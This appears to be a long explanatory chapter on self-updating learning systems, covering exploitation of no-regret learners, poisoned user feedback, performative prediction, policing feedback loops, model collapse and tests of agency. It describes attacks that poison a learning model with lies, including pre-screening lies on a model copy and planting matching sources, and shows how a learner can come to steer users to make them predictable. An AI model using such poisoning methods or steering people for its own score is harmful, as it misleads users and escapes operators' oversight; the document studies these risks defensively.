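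To lower its policy regret, a learner has to account for how its choices affect the opponent. Arora and colleagues do this without modeling the opponent. Their learner repeats one action for a block of rounds, averages the results, and treats the block as a single round. Against tit-for-tat with blocks of ten, after a block of cooperation, cooperating again averages 3 per round, while defecting averages 1.4 because it scores 5 in the first round and 1 in the rest. After a block of defection, cooperating averages 2.7 and defecting averages 1. Cooperating has the higher average in both cases, so the learner comes to cooperate.

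The method works if the opponent's behaviour depends only on a limited number of recent moves and each block is longer than that number. It learns more slowly, with guaranteed regret growing as T to the power ⅔ instead of the square root of T. It also lengthens the horizon of the learner's objective, one of the four limits on a service's scope, from one round to ten, so the learner is rewarded for how the other party comes to behave over those ten rounds.

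If the opponent never forgets, no learner can guarantee low policy regret. With ten options, at least one has a 10 per cent chance or more of being the learner's first choice. An opponent who knows the algorithm can identify that option and, if the learner starts with it, impose a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the learner does. Over 10,000 rounds the learner expects to lose at least about 1,000, while sticking to any other option from the start would have lost nothing, yet its ordinary regret is zero. A customer who leaves for good after one bad recommendation behaves in much the same way.

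### How an opponent can profit from a learner

In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer*, Braverman, Mao and colleagues (2017) asked how much a seller could gain from knowing that a buyer uses a no-regret algorithm. They had advertising auctions in mind, where a bidder may not know the price until after bidding. They cite evidence that most advertisers on Microsoft's search engine Bing bid in ways consistent with low regret.

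In their example, an item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half of the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in a quarter. A fixed price at any of these three amounts earns the seller an average of 25 cents a round, or $300 over 1,200 rounds. Suppose the seller instead gives the item away for the first 600 rounds and then charges $1. The buyer has to decide whether to buy before seeing the price, and for each value it keeps a separate record of how much it has gained by buying.

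When the item is worth 25 cents, the free rounds build up a surplus that lasts for 200 rounds at the high price. When it is worth 50 cents, the surplus lasts until the end. So the buyer pays $200 by buying in every round from 601 to 800 and another $200 by buying in half of the remaining 400 rounds, and the seller earns $400. By offering more options with carefully timed prices, a seller could take almost all of the item's average value of $600.

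The buyer still has no regret. On the rounds when the item was worth 50 cents, it gained nothing overall, the same as if it had never bought. It would have done better to stop at round 800, as it did when the item was worth 25 cents. Braverman and colleagues therefore design an algorithm that also compares its results at each value with those it would have had by following its policy for lower values. Against a buyer using this algorithm, the seller can't earn significantly more than with the best fixed price. A cruder precaution is never to bid more than the item is worth, which in this example cuts the seller's revenue from $400 to $350.

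The original buyer had no way of knowing that the high prices would last. Its weakness comes from relying on running totals. Braverman and colleagues call an algorithm mean-based if it rarely chooses an option whose total so far is well below the best, and they show that standard versions of Hedge and EXP3 are mean-based. A coding assistant that judged packages by months of accepted suggestions could have a similar weakness. An attacker could keep a package useful until the assistant favoured it and only then add harmful code. A longer good record would make the assistant slower to stop favouring the package.

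Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, worked out when this kind of exploitation is possible in general. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the most that the opponent could earn by announcing a fixed mix of moves and letting the learner choose its best reply. Under mild assumptions, the opponent can get very close to that value against any learner with low regret. To see how it can get more, take this game, adapted slightly from theirs, with the opponent's payoff first in each cell:

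| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Mid | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent plays Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The opponent gains only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right, but if it announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid.

Now suppose the opponent announces nothing, plays Top for 500 rounds and then plays Bottom for 500. After the first half, the learner's totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Mid and 0 for Right. Left's total falls below zero within about five rounds of the switch, while Mid's rises by 1 a round and reaches zero only at the end of the game. A learner that follows the totals therefore plays Right for about 495 rounds, and the opponent earns about 990 points from them. Mid would have earned the learner 1 point in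 each of those rounds. The learner still has no regret, because no single option played for the whole game would have beaten the roughly zero points it got.

Swap regret catches this mistake because it measures how much the learner could have gained by replacing every use of one option with another, such as playing Mid whenever it played Right. A standard method converts a low-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret, and Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't get meaningfully more than the Stackelberg value against the converted version. The same limit holds without conversion if the learner has only two options or if the two players' payoffs always add to the same amount. In the second case the Stackelberg value is the minimax value, so the learner risks losing little more than it would with a safe fixed strategy.

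These remedies limit what the opponent can take, but they don't ensure that the learner does well. The cap already applies in the prisoner's dilemma, which has only two options, but Hedge still ends up earning 1 a round against tit-for-tat instead of 3. Arora and colleagues point out that swap regret has the same defect as ordinary regret, since it also assumes the opponent would have made the same moves if the learner had acted differently. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026) finds that computing an opponent's best plan can be very hard, which gives operators some reassurance, although the seller above needed only two prices.

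### Feedback that is false

These guarantees assume that the learner sees its true losses, but a service that learns from its users sees only the losses they report. Suppose two filters have true average losses of 0.3 and 0.5, but attackers control a fifth of the reports and always give the first filter a loss of 1 and the second a loss of 0. The average reported losses become 0.44 and 0.40, so Hedge moves to the worse filter, even though its regret on the reported losses is as low as before.

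According to *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems* (2021), if losses are random apart from some corrupted ones, a version of Hedge suffers extra regret at most in proportion to the total corruption, so a little tampering does only a little damage. This is reassuring if attackers are a tiny share of the users, but much less so if they can open accounts freely.

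Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of a system corrupted by its users. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in March 2016 and withdrew it within about a day, after it had posted racist and sexist messages. Ingram (2016), in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, called Tay an experiment in real-time machine learning. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes a claim on Tay's website that Tay got smarter the more people chatted with it.

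There is little evidence that abuse changed Tay's weights. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter reported in *Microsoft creates human like chatbot* (2016) that users could make Tay post a message by telling it to repeat after them, which a program with fixed weights can also do. According to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, Tay began by parroting users and went on to generate offensive messages of its own. Those messages could have come from online learning, earlier messages in a conversation, or the original training data. Peter Lee, who ran Microsoft's research division, admitted "a critical oversight for this specific attack" but did not explain how Tay learned. Tay is therefore safer to cite as evidence that hostile users will find a new chatbot's weak points within hours than as evidence that they can rewrite its weights.

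### Lies in a stream of claims

*Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (Metales and Grabenheinrich, October 2026) provides better evidence from a controlled experiment. It fed small language models a mixture of true and false claims and measured which ones the models later asserted. The models had between 1.5 and 3 billion weights, and each learned through a LoRA adapter while its original weights stayed frozen. The true claims were 400 facts about invented people, which no model could have learned beforehand. Half of the false claims contradicted real facts that the model had already learned, and the other half were about the invented people. The main tests used 171 false claims, which made up 30 per cent of the total.

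The basic learner, like Google's Titans design, learned from surprising claims, meaning those to which it gave a low probability. A surprising claim is likely to be new, but a lie about a known fact is surprising too. The learner ended up asserting 99 to 100 per cent of the lies about known facts and 68 to 86 per cent of the lies about invented people. A second learner, which picked the same number of claims at random, took in lies at almost the same overall rate but asserted fewer of those about known facts (89 per cent).

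The regression test that Metales and Grabenheinrich had expected to be their main protection barely reduced the proportion of lies in what their model learned. After each small batch of learning, the test checked the model on unrelated facts and undid the update if the scores had fallen too far. When a judge that was right 70 per cent of the time screened the claims first, lies made up 15.3 per cent of what the model learned without the test and 14.7 per cent with it, while the share of new facts learned fell from 67 to 40 per cent. A lie about one fact barely affects answers about others, so the test mostly threw away good updates along with bad ones. A short test before each release of a coding model could miss a targeted falsehood for the same reason.

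Other checks worked better but had drawbacks. The first required a judge to approve every claim. The second held back any claim that the original frozen model strongly contradicted. The third, an evidence check, let a held-back claim through if a trusted source stated the same thing. For the next test, the researchers added 100 genuine updates, in which a fact the model knew had changed. The table gives the results for the smallest model, with a simulated judge that was right 90 per cent of the time and sources for half the claims.

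| Checks in use | Genuine updates learned | New facts learned | Lies about known facts believed | Old facts kept | Lies per 1,000 claims learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (surprise only) | 99% | 77% | 100% | 88% | 257 |
| Judge | 90% | 81% | 18% | 93% | 44 |
| Judge and contradiction check | 24% | 60% | 7% | 97% | 32 |
| Judge, contradiction check and evidence check | 62% | 72% | 9% | 94% | 24 |

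The contradiction check blocked about three-quarters of the genuine updates because it reacts to disagreement, whether the new claim is true or false. Given a lie about a known fact and a genuine update, it ranked the lie as more suspicious only 53 per cent of the time. An attacker with a copy of the model could also test lies in advance and submit only those that pass.

The evidence check recovered many of the lost updates, but only where a source existed, and it depended completely on the sources being genuine. When attackers planted a matching source for 30 per cent of the lies about known facts, the model learned 29 per cent of those lies. The number of lies per 1,000 learned claims rose to 65, compared with 41 for the judge alone in the same runs. Outdated sources let in no lies, but when 30 per cent of the sourced updates came with an old source, the share of updates learned fell from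 63 to 48 per cent.

Real language models, used as judges, were much stricter than the simulated one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash approved only about 2 of 170 lies in each run, but it also rejected about half of the true claims, almost exactly those without a source. Two smaller judges accepted just 30 and 40 per cent of genuine updates even when they were given a source and told it was correct, evidently because they relied on what they had learned in training. An operator who measured only how many lies a judge caught would overrate these judges, because that measure leaves out the true claims they rejected.

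Running the contradiction check first cut calls to the judge by 43 per cent, from about 661 to 374 a run. But about 180 claims were still waiting for review at the end of each run, and Metales and Grabenheinrich did not measure how much work it would take to review them. They tested only short factual claims and models of up to 3 billion weights, and the only attacker who adapted was the one who screened lies in advance. A persistent opponent would search for lies that the judge accepts, so a judge's average accuracy probably overstates the protection it gives.

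None of the checks could settle a claim that was new, had no source and concerned something the model knew nothing about. Metales and Grabenheinrich suggest holding such claims in an erasable memory and adding them to the weights only after enough independent sources have confirmed them. That might keep out many lies, but the service could then learn only as fast as confirmations arrived, and an operator who wanted to respond to an attack within minutes would lose much of the reason for learning online.

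## What happens when a system learns from data that its own outputs have shaped?

The data a service collects in deployment can mislead it even if every user is honest, because the service's own outputs help produce that data. A traffic forecast sends drivers to another road, and a coding assistant's suggestions become part of the code on which it later trains. This feedback loop can stabilize, keep amplifying itself, or gradually erode what the system had learned. The result depends on how strongly the outputs affect the data and what else the data contains.

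### When retraining settles

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects an applicant to default charges a higher interest rate, and the higher rate makes default more likely. When the bank retrains its model on the results, the data describe borrowers whose rates were based on the previous model's predictions.

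Let θ stand for the model's weights and D(θ) for the distribution of data that appears once people are using that model. Retraining picks the weights that minimise the average loss ℓ on the data the current model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average ℓ(z; θ) over data z from D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data returns the same weights. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point, from any starting weights, if

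ε < γ / β

The sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data distribution can move when the model's weights move by a distance of 1, measured by how far probability must be shifted to turn the old distribution into the new one. The smoothness, β, is the most that the gradient of the loss can change when the data or the weights move by 1. The strong convexity, γ, is the loss's least curvature anywhere, so a large γ means that the loss rises steeply as the weights move away from their best value. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ.

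If the model is a single number and the loss is squared error, (outcome − prediction)², then β and γ are both 2. The condition becomes ε < 1, so raising the prediction by one unit must move the outcomes by less than one unit.

Suppose the coding assistant estimates how many minutes a routine job will take, and programmers tend to fill the time they expect to need, so jobs average 10 minutes plus 0.5 times the estimate. Retraining under squared loss sets the next estimate to the average of the latest times. Starting from 10, the estimates run 15, 17.5, 18.75 and so on, halving the distance to 20 each round. When the estimate is 20, jobs do average 20 minutes. If the factor is 1.1 instead of 0.5, the estimates run 21, 33.1, 46.4 and grow without limit. The only estimate that would match its own results is then −100 minutes, and retraining moves the estimates away from it.

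Retraining can also oscillate forever. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise, like a road that jams whenever drivers hear that it will probably be clear. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0, and no stable point exists.

They also show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of their assumptions is missing. A deep network's loss isn't bowl-shaped, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining the coding assistant's full set of weights will converge. It is more useful for showing what to measure, which is how far users' behaviour moves when the model changes.

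Updating more often doesn't necessarily help. In *Performative Prediction*, a survey with the same main title, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain that a learner that updates and redeploys after every example can converge under the same condition, provided its steps shrink over time. Releasing updates in batches takes fewer deployments but more data, and it converges faster when the model's influence is strong. Shrinking steps also make a service slower to respond to change, which is a drawback if it learns online in order to keep up.

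### Settling and steering

Now suppose that the estimate also affects how much the times vary. Programmers who expect a longer job pace themselves and finish at more regular times, so that the variance is 2 × (30 − estimate), for estimates up to 30. The expected squared loss is the variance plus the square of the average error:

loss = 2(30 − p) + (10 − 0.5p)²

where p is the estimate. Retraining still settles at 20, because under squared loss it follows only the average. The average error there is zero and the variance is 20, so the loss is 20. But the formula has its minimum at p = 24. Jobs then average 22 minutes, so the estimate is 2 minutes too high, which adds 4 to the loss, while the variance falls to 12. The total is 16. A learner that counts its own influence therefore picks 24 and accepts a biased prediction, because people become more predictable. Its score improves even though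 every job now takes two minutes longer.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these effects by splitting a new model's loss after release into its loss on today's data and the change in that loss once people respond. They call reducing the first part learning and reducing the second part steering. On the data that an estimate of 20 produces, an estimate of 24 has a loss of 36, which is the data's variance of 20 plus the squared error of 16. People's response to the new estimate then lowers its loss by 20, to 16. Retraining uses only the loss on today's data, which is 36 for the new estimate and 20 for the current one, so the estimate stays at 20. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data at such a point never provide evidence against the model, even if another model would have a lower loss after release.

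Blind retraining is not designed to gain from steering people, but a company could find that gain unintentionally by testing estimates on live users. If it tried an estimate of 21 on some of them, their loss would be 18.25 instead of 20. An estimate of 22 would give a loss of 17, and further trials would lead to an estimate of 24. The company would not have to model the programmers' reactions, because the trials measure the loss after people have reacted. Cursor chooses between versions of its coding models partly through trials on live users. Experiments are needed to establish whether learning systems have actually come to influence people in this way, but the arithmetic shows that how updates are chosen can matter as much as how often they are made.

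When a model only weakly influences its data, steering is limited as well as instability. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for a strongly convex loss, the weights that retraining would leave unchanged are at most 2Lε/γ from the weights that perform best once people's reactions are counted. Here L is the fastest rate at which the loss can change with the data, ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model, and γ measures how strongly convex the loss is. If people hardly react to a model, the weights that exploit their reactions are therefore close to the weights that retraining would reach anyway.

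### Under strong influence

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that retraining can settle even when the model's influence is very strong, if training also penalises large predictions. Let s be the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the model, b the strength of the model's influence and δ the size of the penalty. The next prediction is then

pₜ₊₁ = (s + b pₜ) / (1 + δ)

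and for positive b it converges whenever δ is greater than b − 1. In the runaway version of the coding example, s is 10 and b is 1.1. With δ = 2.2, the estimates fall from 10 to 6.6, then 5.4, and settle near 4.8. At that estimate the jobs average about 15.2 minutes. The loop has become stable, but the estimate is more than ten minutes too low.

Hardt accepts that a system retrained on data it has shaped will get the numbers wrong, but argues that it will still get the ranking right. Even if an item's position on the page accounts for 90 per cent of what drives clicks and its quality for 10 per cent, repeated retraining should eventually rank items by quality. This is encouraging for recommenders such as ByteDance's, which mainly need to put videos in the right order.

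But the argument for ranking holds only if the model influences every item equally. Hardt also works out the case where the influence varies, and each item's prediction then settles at its own s/(1 + δ − b). Without a penalty, a video with s = 10 and b = 0.5 settles at 20, while a better video with s = 12 and b = 0.2 settles at 15. The worse video ranks first because its viewers are easier to sway. A recommender that has stopped changing may therefore be ranking videos partly by how easily their audiences are swayed.

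### Police records that follow the patrols

In the examples so far, the model changes what people do, but a model can also distort its data without changing the world, by determining which parts of the world people observe. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that uses past crime records to decide where to send police. Officers find crime only where they go, and the software adds what they find to its records.

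Their model has one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Each morning the officer draws a ball, visits the area of that colour and puts the ball back. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The share of each colour is the system's current estimate of where crime happens.

Each colour of ball in the model represents an area. A colour gains balls in proportion to its area's crime rate multiplied by its current share of the balls, so an area with more records gets more visits and therefore still more records. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the system never learns this. Their shares settle at a random value that depends on the starting balls and early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely in the long run. If one area has a crime rate of 10 per cent and the other 11 per cent, the second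 area's share goes to 100 per cent with certainty.

However, reaching that limit could take an extremely long time. If we ignore chance and start with one ball for each area, the second area would hold 90 per cent of the balls only after about 3.5 billion discoveries in the first. Forgetting old records speeds this up greatly, because the urn stays small and each new ball counts for more. PredPol, the commercial system that Ensign and colleagues examined, forgets old records because it trains on a limited window of recent data. An online learner that gives most weight to recent examples would have the same weakness.

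Their simulations used data from Oakland, California. They estimated 3.69 drug incidents a day in the area with the most recorded crime and 2.82 in the area with the second most, so dividing police in proportion to these rates would send 56.7 per cent of them to the first area. When each ball in the urn had a 1 per cent chance of disappearing every round, the simulation eventually assigned all the police to that area.

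Crimes that residents report reduce the problem because they enter the records wherever the police are. If reported and discovered crimes are weighted equally and the two areas have rates of 10 and 11 per cent, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first area 46.4 per cent of the visits, close to its correct share of 47.6 per cent. With rates of 10 and 30 per cent, the first area gets about 18 per cent instead of 25. The error is largest when the areas differ substantially, which is also when a forecast would be most useful.

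Their correction discards a share of each area's records equal to that area's share of police visits. If the officer goes to one area 90 per cent of the time, the system drops 90 per cent of the crimes discovered there and 10 per cent of those discovered in the other. For the areas with rates of 10 and 11 per cent, if the second gets 90 per cent of the visits, it adds 0.9 × 0.11 × 0.1 = 0.0099 records a day on average, and the first adds 0.1 × 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.0090. The ratio of new records is then 11 to 10, the same as the ratio of the areas' rates.

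The correction requires no change to the forecasting software. Ensign and colleagues simulated a year of PredPol 300 times, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of data. Its forecasts varied wildly from run to run without the correction, but fluctuated noisily around the correct ratio with it. The correction and the simulations both assume that officers and residents record crime at its true rate. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting differs by area and type of crime, and warn that the correction might fail in that case.

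The coding assistant has a similar problem. If it recommends one of two equally good packages 90 per cent of the time, it will collect about nine times as many acceptances for that package as for the other. An operator can correct for this only by recording how likely the assistant was to make each recommendation. Even then, no correction can recover information about a package that the assistant never recommends.

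### Models trained on their own output

A generative model can influence its data more directly by writing some of it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) uses "model collapse" for the damage that builds up when each generation of models trains on the output of the previous one. A model loses information about rare cases in early collapse, and by late collapse its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variety.

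The main cause is sampling. Suppose one sentence in a thousand in the original data mentions an unusual programming language. A random sample of 1,000 sentences has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, a model that learns the sample's frequencies perfectly will never mention the language, and neither will any model trained only on its output. If each new model learns only from a sample of the previous one's output, eventually every output is the same. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the spread of a bell curve similarly shrinks to zero when it is repeatedly re-estimated from its own samples. Errors also arise when a network can't represent the true distribution or its training method doesn't find the best weights.

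To test this in language models, the researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. The generated text formed an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next generation of the model on it and repeated the cycle for nine generations.

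The researchers tested every generation on real articles, measuring perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Training on the real articles had reduced it from 115 to 34. Later generations trained without real data lost 20 to 28 points of that improvement. When the researchers mixed a random 10 per cent of the original data into each generation's training, the loss was minor. However, they also trained those models for ten passes through the data instead of five, so the real data may not account for the whole difference.

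Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with confused remarks about architecture, and the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition made the models worse, so repeated phrases were not the underlying cause of the decline. The researchers' use of beam search may have contributed, because it looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones.

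### Keeping the real data

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that earlier studies mostly replaced old data with new, whereas in practice data accumulate. They trained successive language models with 9 to 125 million weights, each from scratch, beginning with a collection of simple children's stories. When each new model trained only on the previous model's output, error on the test stories rose with each generation. The error stayed level or fell when they kept the original stories and added each generation's output to them.

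The accumulated datasets were larger, so the researchers also tried replacing the data with an equally large set of purely generated stories. The models still got worse, though more slowly. Generating text with less randomness made them decline faster, which fits the suspicion about beam search.

They explain the difference with linear regression, where each model fits a straight line to noisy outcomes generated by earlier models. The table gives the test error as a multiple of the first model's.

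| Data for each new model | Tenth model | Hundredth model |
|---|---|---|
| The previous model's output, in a fixed amount | 10 | 100 |
| The previous model's output, in an amount that grows each generation | 2.93 | 5.19 |
| The original data and all output so far | 1.55 | 1.63 |

When data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The error therefore stays bounded, even though real data make up 1 per cent of the hundredth model's training set.

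Image models that generated faces still got worse under accumulation, though much more slowly, and they stopped producing details such as glasses. Even when the error is bounded, it can be larger than necessary. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a finding that accumulating generated data can leave a worse model than training on the real data alone.

### How much real data is enough

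In 2026 researchers still disagreed about how much real data a training loop needs to prevent model collapse, though few disputed that enough of it can. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) calls collapse inevitable when models train only on generated data and says that even a small generated share can cause it. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) cites evidence that small, fixed proportions of real data don't stop collapse, and says the amount required is still an open question.

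Hardt appears to reach the opposite conclusion, that any constant share of fresh real data, however small, eventually brings the model to the real distribution. But the proof assumes that every model learns its training distribution perfectly, with no sampling error. Under that assumption, even a model trained entirely on its own output stays the same instead of collapsing. The proof therefore leaves out the main cause of collapse that Shumailov and colleagues identified, so a company can't use it to determine how much real data will protect a model trained on a limited sample.

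The disagreement is also partly about what "model collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found at least four uses of the term, including error that grows without limit and output that shrinks to a few types. A coding assistant that lost its ability in one rare programming language but remained accurate on average would have suffered early collapse and still pass a test for bounded average error, so average error would be the wrong measure for its users.

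Hardt's calculation also shows a drawback of keeping all the data, which is that it preserves the faults of a bad first model as well as the strengths of a good one. Suppose the first model was trained on poor data and 10 per cent of each later batch is real. If each model trains only on the newest batch, the original fault falls to a tenth of its size after 22 rounds. If the company keeps every batch, the fault shrinks roughly as the number of rounds to the power −0.1, so the same improvement takes about ten billion rounds.

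A self-updating service may be closer to replacing its old data than to accumulating data. If an online learner discards each example after one update, only its weights retain anything of the original data. The most reassuring experiments, by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, trained a new model from scratch for each generation. *SIGMA* (2026) comes closer to the problem of a live service by comparing models that restart from the same base model each generation with models that inherit the previous generation's weights.

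The coding assistant has some protection, because some of the evidence it learns from is not its own output. Programmers reject bad suggestions, and a program either runs or crashes. The operator can also store human-written code from before the launch and keep training the assistant on it, as in the replay methods used against forgetting. After the launch, human-written and generated code are harder to keep apart. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a way to detect generated text in training data, notes that the earlier studies of collapse offer no procedure for judging an unlabelled collection. The operator can log each suggestion, but programmers then edit the suggestions, copy them into other projects and publish the results, so the assistant will have partly written much of the code the operator later collects.

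## When does a system that updates itself count as an agent?

A service that learns from data it has helped to shape can end up influencing people even if nobody designed it to. Whether that makes it an agent depends on the definition. Under one causal definition, a service becomes an agent once it updates its weights in response to the results of its own outputs, so even an online spam filter qualifies. The behaviour that worries safety researchers arises only if training also favours outputs because they change what happens in the world, and the worry is greater when the training score depends on events further in the future.

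### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

For the philosopher Daniel Dennett, a system counts as an agent if treating it as though it were pursuing a goal helps an observer understand and predict its behaviour. He called this way of treating a system the intentional stance. For example, anyone who assumes that the Go program KataGo is trying to win can guess many of its moves without following its calculations. KataGo's weights stay frozen during play, so a system doesn't have to learn while in use to be an agent in this sense.

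This standard may count too many things as agents. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. "It is trying to stop the water" describes the rock's effect very well. Laurent Orseau and others had earlier formalised Dennett's idea by counting a system as an agent if stating an objective shortens the description of its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues object that this test may still count the rock as an agent. The test also fails for a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice, because no objective could shorten the description.

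### A causal test

Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. For example, a firm would change its prices if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe is not an agent under this definition because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The right-hand square contains cheese with probability 0.9, and otherwise the cheese is on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. Going right finds the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left finds it with probability 0.3. An experimenter could then proceed as follows:

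1. List the variables (the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese) and the rule that determines each one. The rule for the choice is the mouse's habit of going left or right.
2. Change one rule, hold the others fixed, and let the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse switches to going left.
3. Cut the choice off from its consequences and repeat the change. If the mouse lands on a random square whatever it chooses, moving the cheese no longer affects its habit. The habit was therefore responding to the cheese because of where the choice led.
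4. Cut each consequence off from whatever follows it. If getting the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice. Position was only a means to the cheese, which is the goal.

Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies agents and their goals under certain assumptions, one of which is that agents respond optimally to every change. Without those assumptions, it can identify agents where there are none. It can also count two agents with the same goal as one.

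A thermostat fails the test. If an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But if its designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together pass. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that a frozen reinforcement learning policy (the trained system's rule for choosing actions) is generally not an agent, but that the training process that produced it is. They think safety work often needs to include the creation process, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

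The process that creates a self-updating service continues while the service is in use. If programmers start rejecting the coding assistant's long suggestions, a self-updating version will shorten them, while a frozen version will not. The self-updating version would stop adjusting if acceptance no longer depended on what it suggested, so it passes the test by itself, with acceptance as its goal. A periodically retrained assistant passes only when considered together with its company. Moving from tested releases to live updates removes the people who used to examine each change, but it doesn't necessarily make the whole arrangement more goal-directed.

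A system with frozen weights can also pass the test. A network trained by RL², for example, adapts through its memory, so it can pass if the experimenter gives it enough time within an episode to detect a change in what its actions do.

### What the test leaves undecided

Kenton and colleagues also apply their test to actor-critic learning, a common design in reinforcement learning. One component, the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the other, the actor, uses those predictions to choose actions. The test classifies the critic as an agent whose goal is accurate prediction. By the same reasoning, an online spam filter is an agent, because it adapts when the relation between its answers and its error score changes. Its goal may only be a low error on the next email.

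Passing the test also doesn't show that a system exploits its influence. In the earlier example of job estimates, jobs took 10 minutes plus half the estimate, and retraining settled on an estimate of 20. If programmers became less suggestible, so that jobs took 10 minutes plus 0.3 times the estimate, it would settle at about 14.3. The estimate adapts to a change in its effect on people, but retraining is only following the latest average. To find out whether the system exploits its influence, an experimenter would have to check whether it moves away from the average when doing so makes people easier to predict.

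This difficulty affects a proposed remedy for manipulative recommenders. The remedy scores a recommendation by the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, so that changing those opinions wouldn't raise the score. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such a model from past clicks, which already reflect how people responded to recommendations. If people responded differently, the predicted clicks would change and so would the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues take this dependence as a sign of goal-directed influence on the user. The job estimates suggest a more cautious reading, that the dependence makes such influence possible but doesn't show that training has produced it.

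*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) raises the further objection that the test finds an agent in a model that represents the rules as separate variables, but not in essentially the same model without those variables. The paper instead proposes a continuous measure based on how well assuming a goal predicts behaviour, which is a graded version of Dennett's idea.

### Degrees and points of view

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) likewise treats agency in machine-learning systems as a matter of degree. It argues that economic and military incentives encourage developers to build more agentic systems, and that people remain responsible for preventing harm even when they recognise agency in an algorithm. Treating agency as a matter of degree makes the word more useful to an operator, who can say that permission to run commands and a six-month objective each make the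 coding assistant more of an agent, without having to decide whether either one turns it into an agent.

In reinforcement learning, "agent" usually means the part of the system that chooses actions, so researchers ask what kind of agent it is. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel and Precup, 2023) defines a continual learning agent as one that we can understand as carrying out an implicit search forever. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) explains the idea in terms of fixed base behaviours. A learner switches among them, and has stopped learning if it eventually adopts one permanently.

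Whether Hedge ever stops learning depends on which behaviours go into the set. If each of the ten frozen filters in the earlier example is a base behaviour, Hedge may keep switching among them forever. If the whole Hedge rule counts as one base behaviour, it settled before the first round. We can therefore use the definition to show that a service never stops learning, relative to some set, but not to determine whether the service is pursuing anything in the world. Abel and Precup treat continual supervised learning, where the task is to predict labels, as a special case.

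In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal and argue that it can only be measured relative to a reference frame. They support this by arguing that properties earlier writers considered essential to agency each depend on the frame.

The choice of frame can change which goal the test identifies. Kenton and colleagues note that if a model leaves out a system's real goal but includes that goal's immediate causes, the test labels those causes as the goal. Suppose an operator trains the coding assistant on whether users still subscribe after six months. An auditor who records only suggestions and acceptances could conclude that the assistant aims at acceptance. Although the answer depends on the frame, some answers are better than others, and the auditor can improve the frame by also recording subscriptions and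 watching for longer.

### Four systems compared

The table applies these definitions to four systems. The online predictor updates only on the error of its latest prediction. The long-run learner could be the coding assistant with the six-month objective.

| | Thermostat | Frozen spam filter | Online predictor | Long-run learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional stance: does assuming a goal help? | Slightly | Somewhat | Yes, the goal of accuracy | Yes, the goal of keeping subscribers |
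| Kenton and colleagues: does the running system pass? | No | No | Yes, with its error score as the goal | Yes, with subscriptions as the goal |
| The same test, including the creation process | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Abel and Precup: does it keep learning? | No | No | Yes, if it never settles | Yes, if it never settles |
| Does its training score cover later effects on the world? | It has no training score | No | No | Yes |

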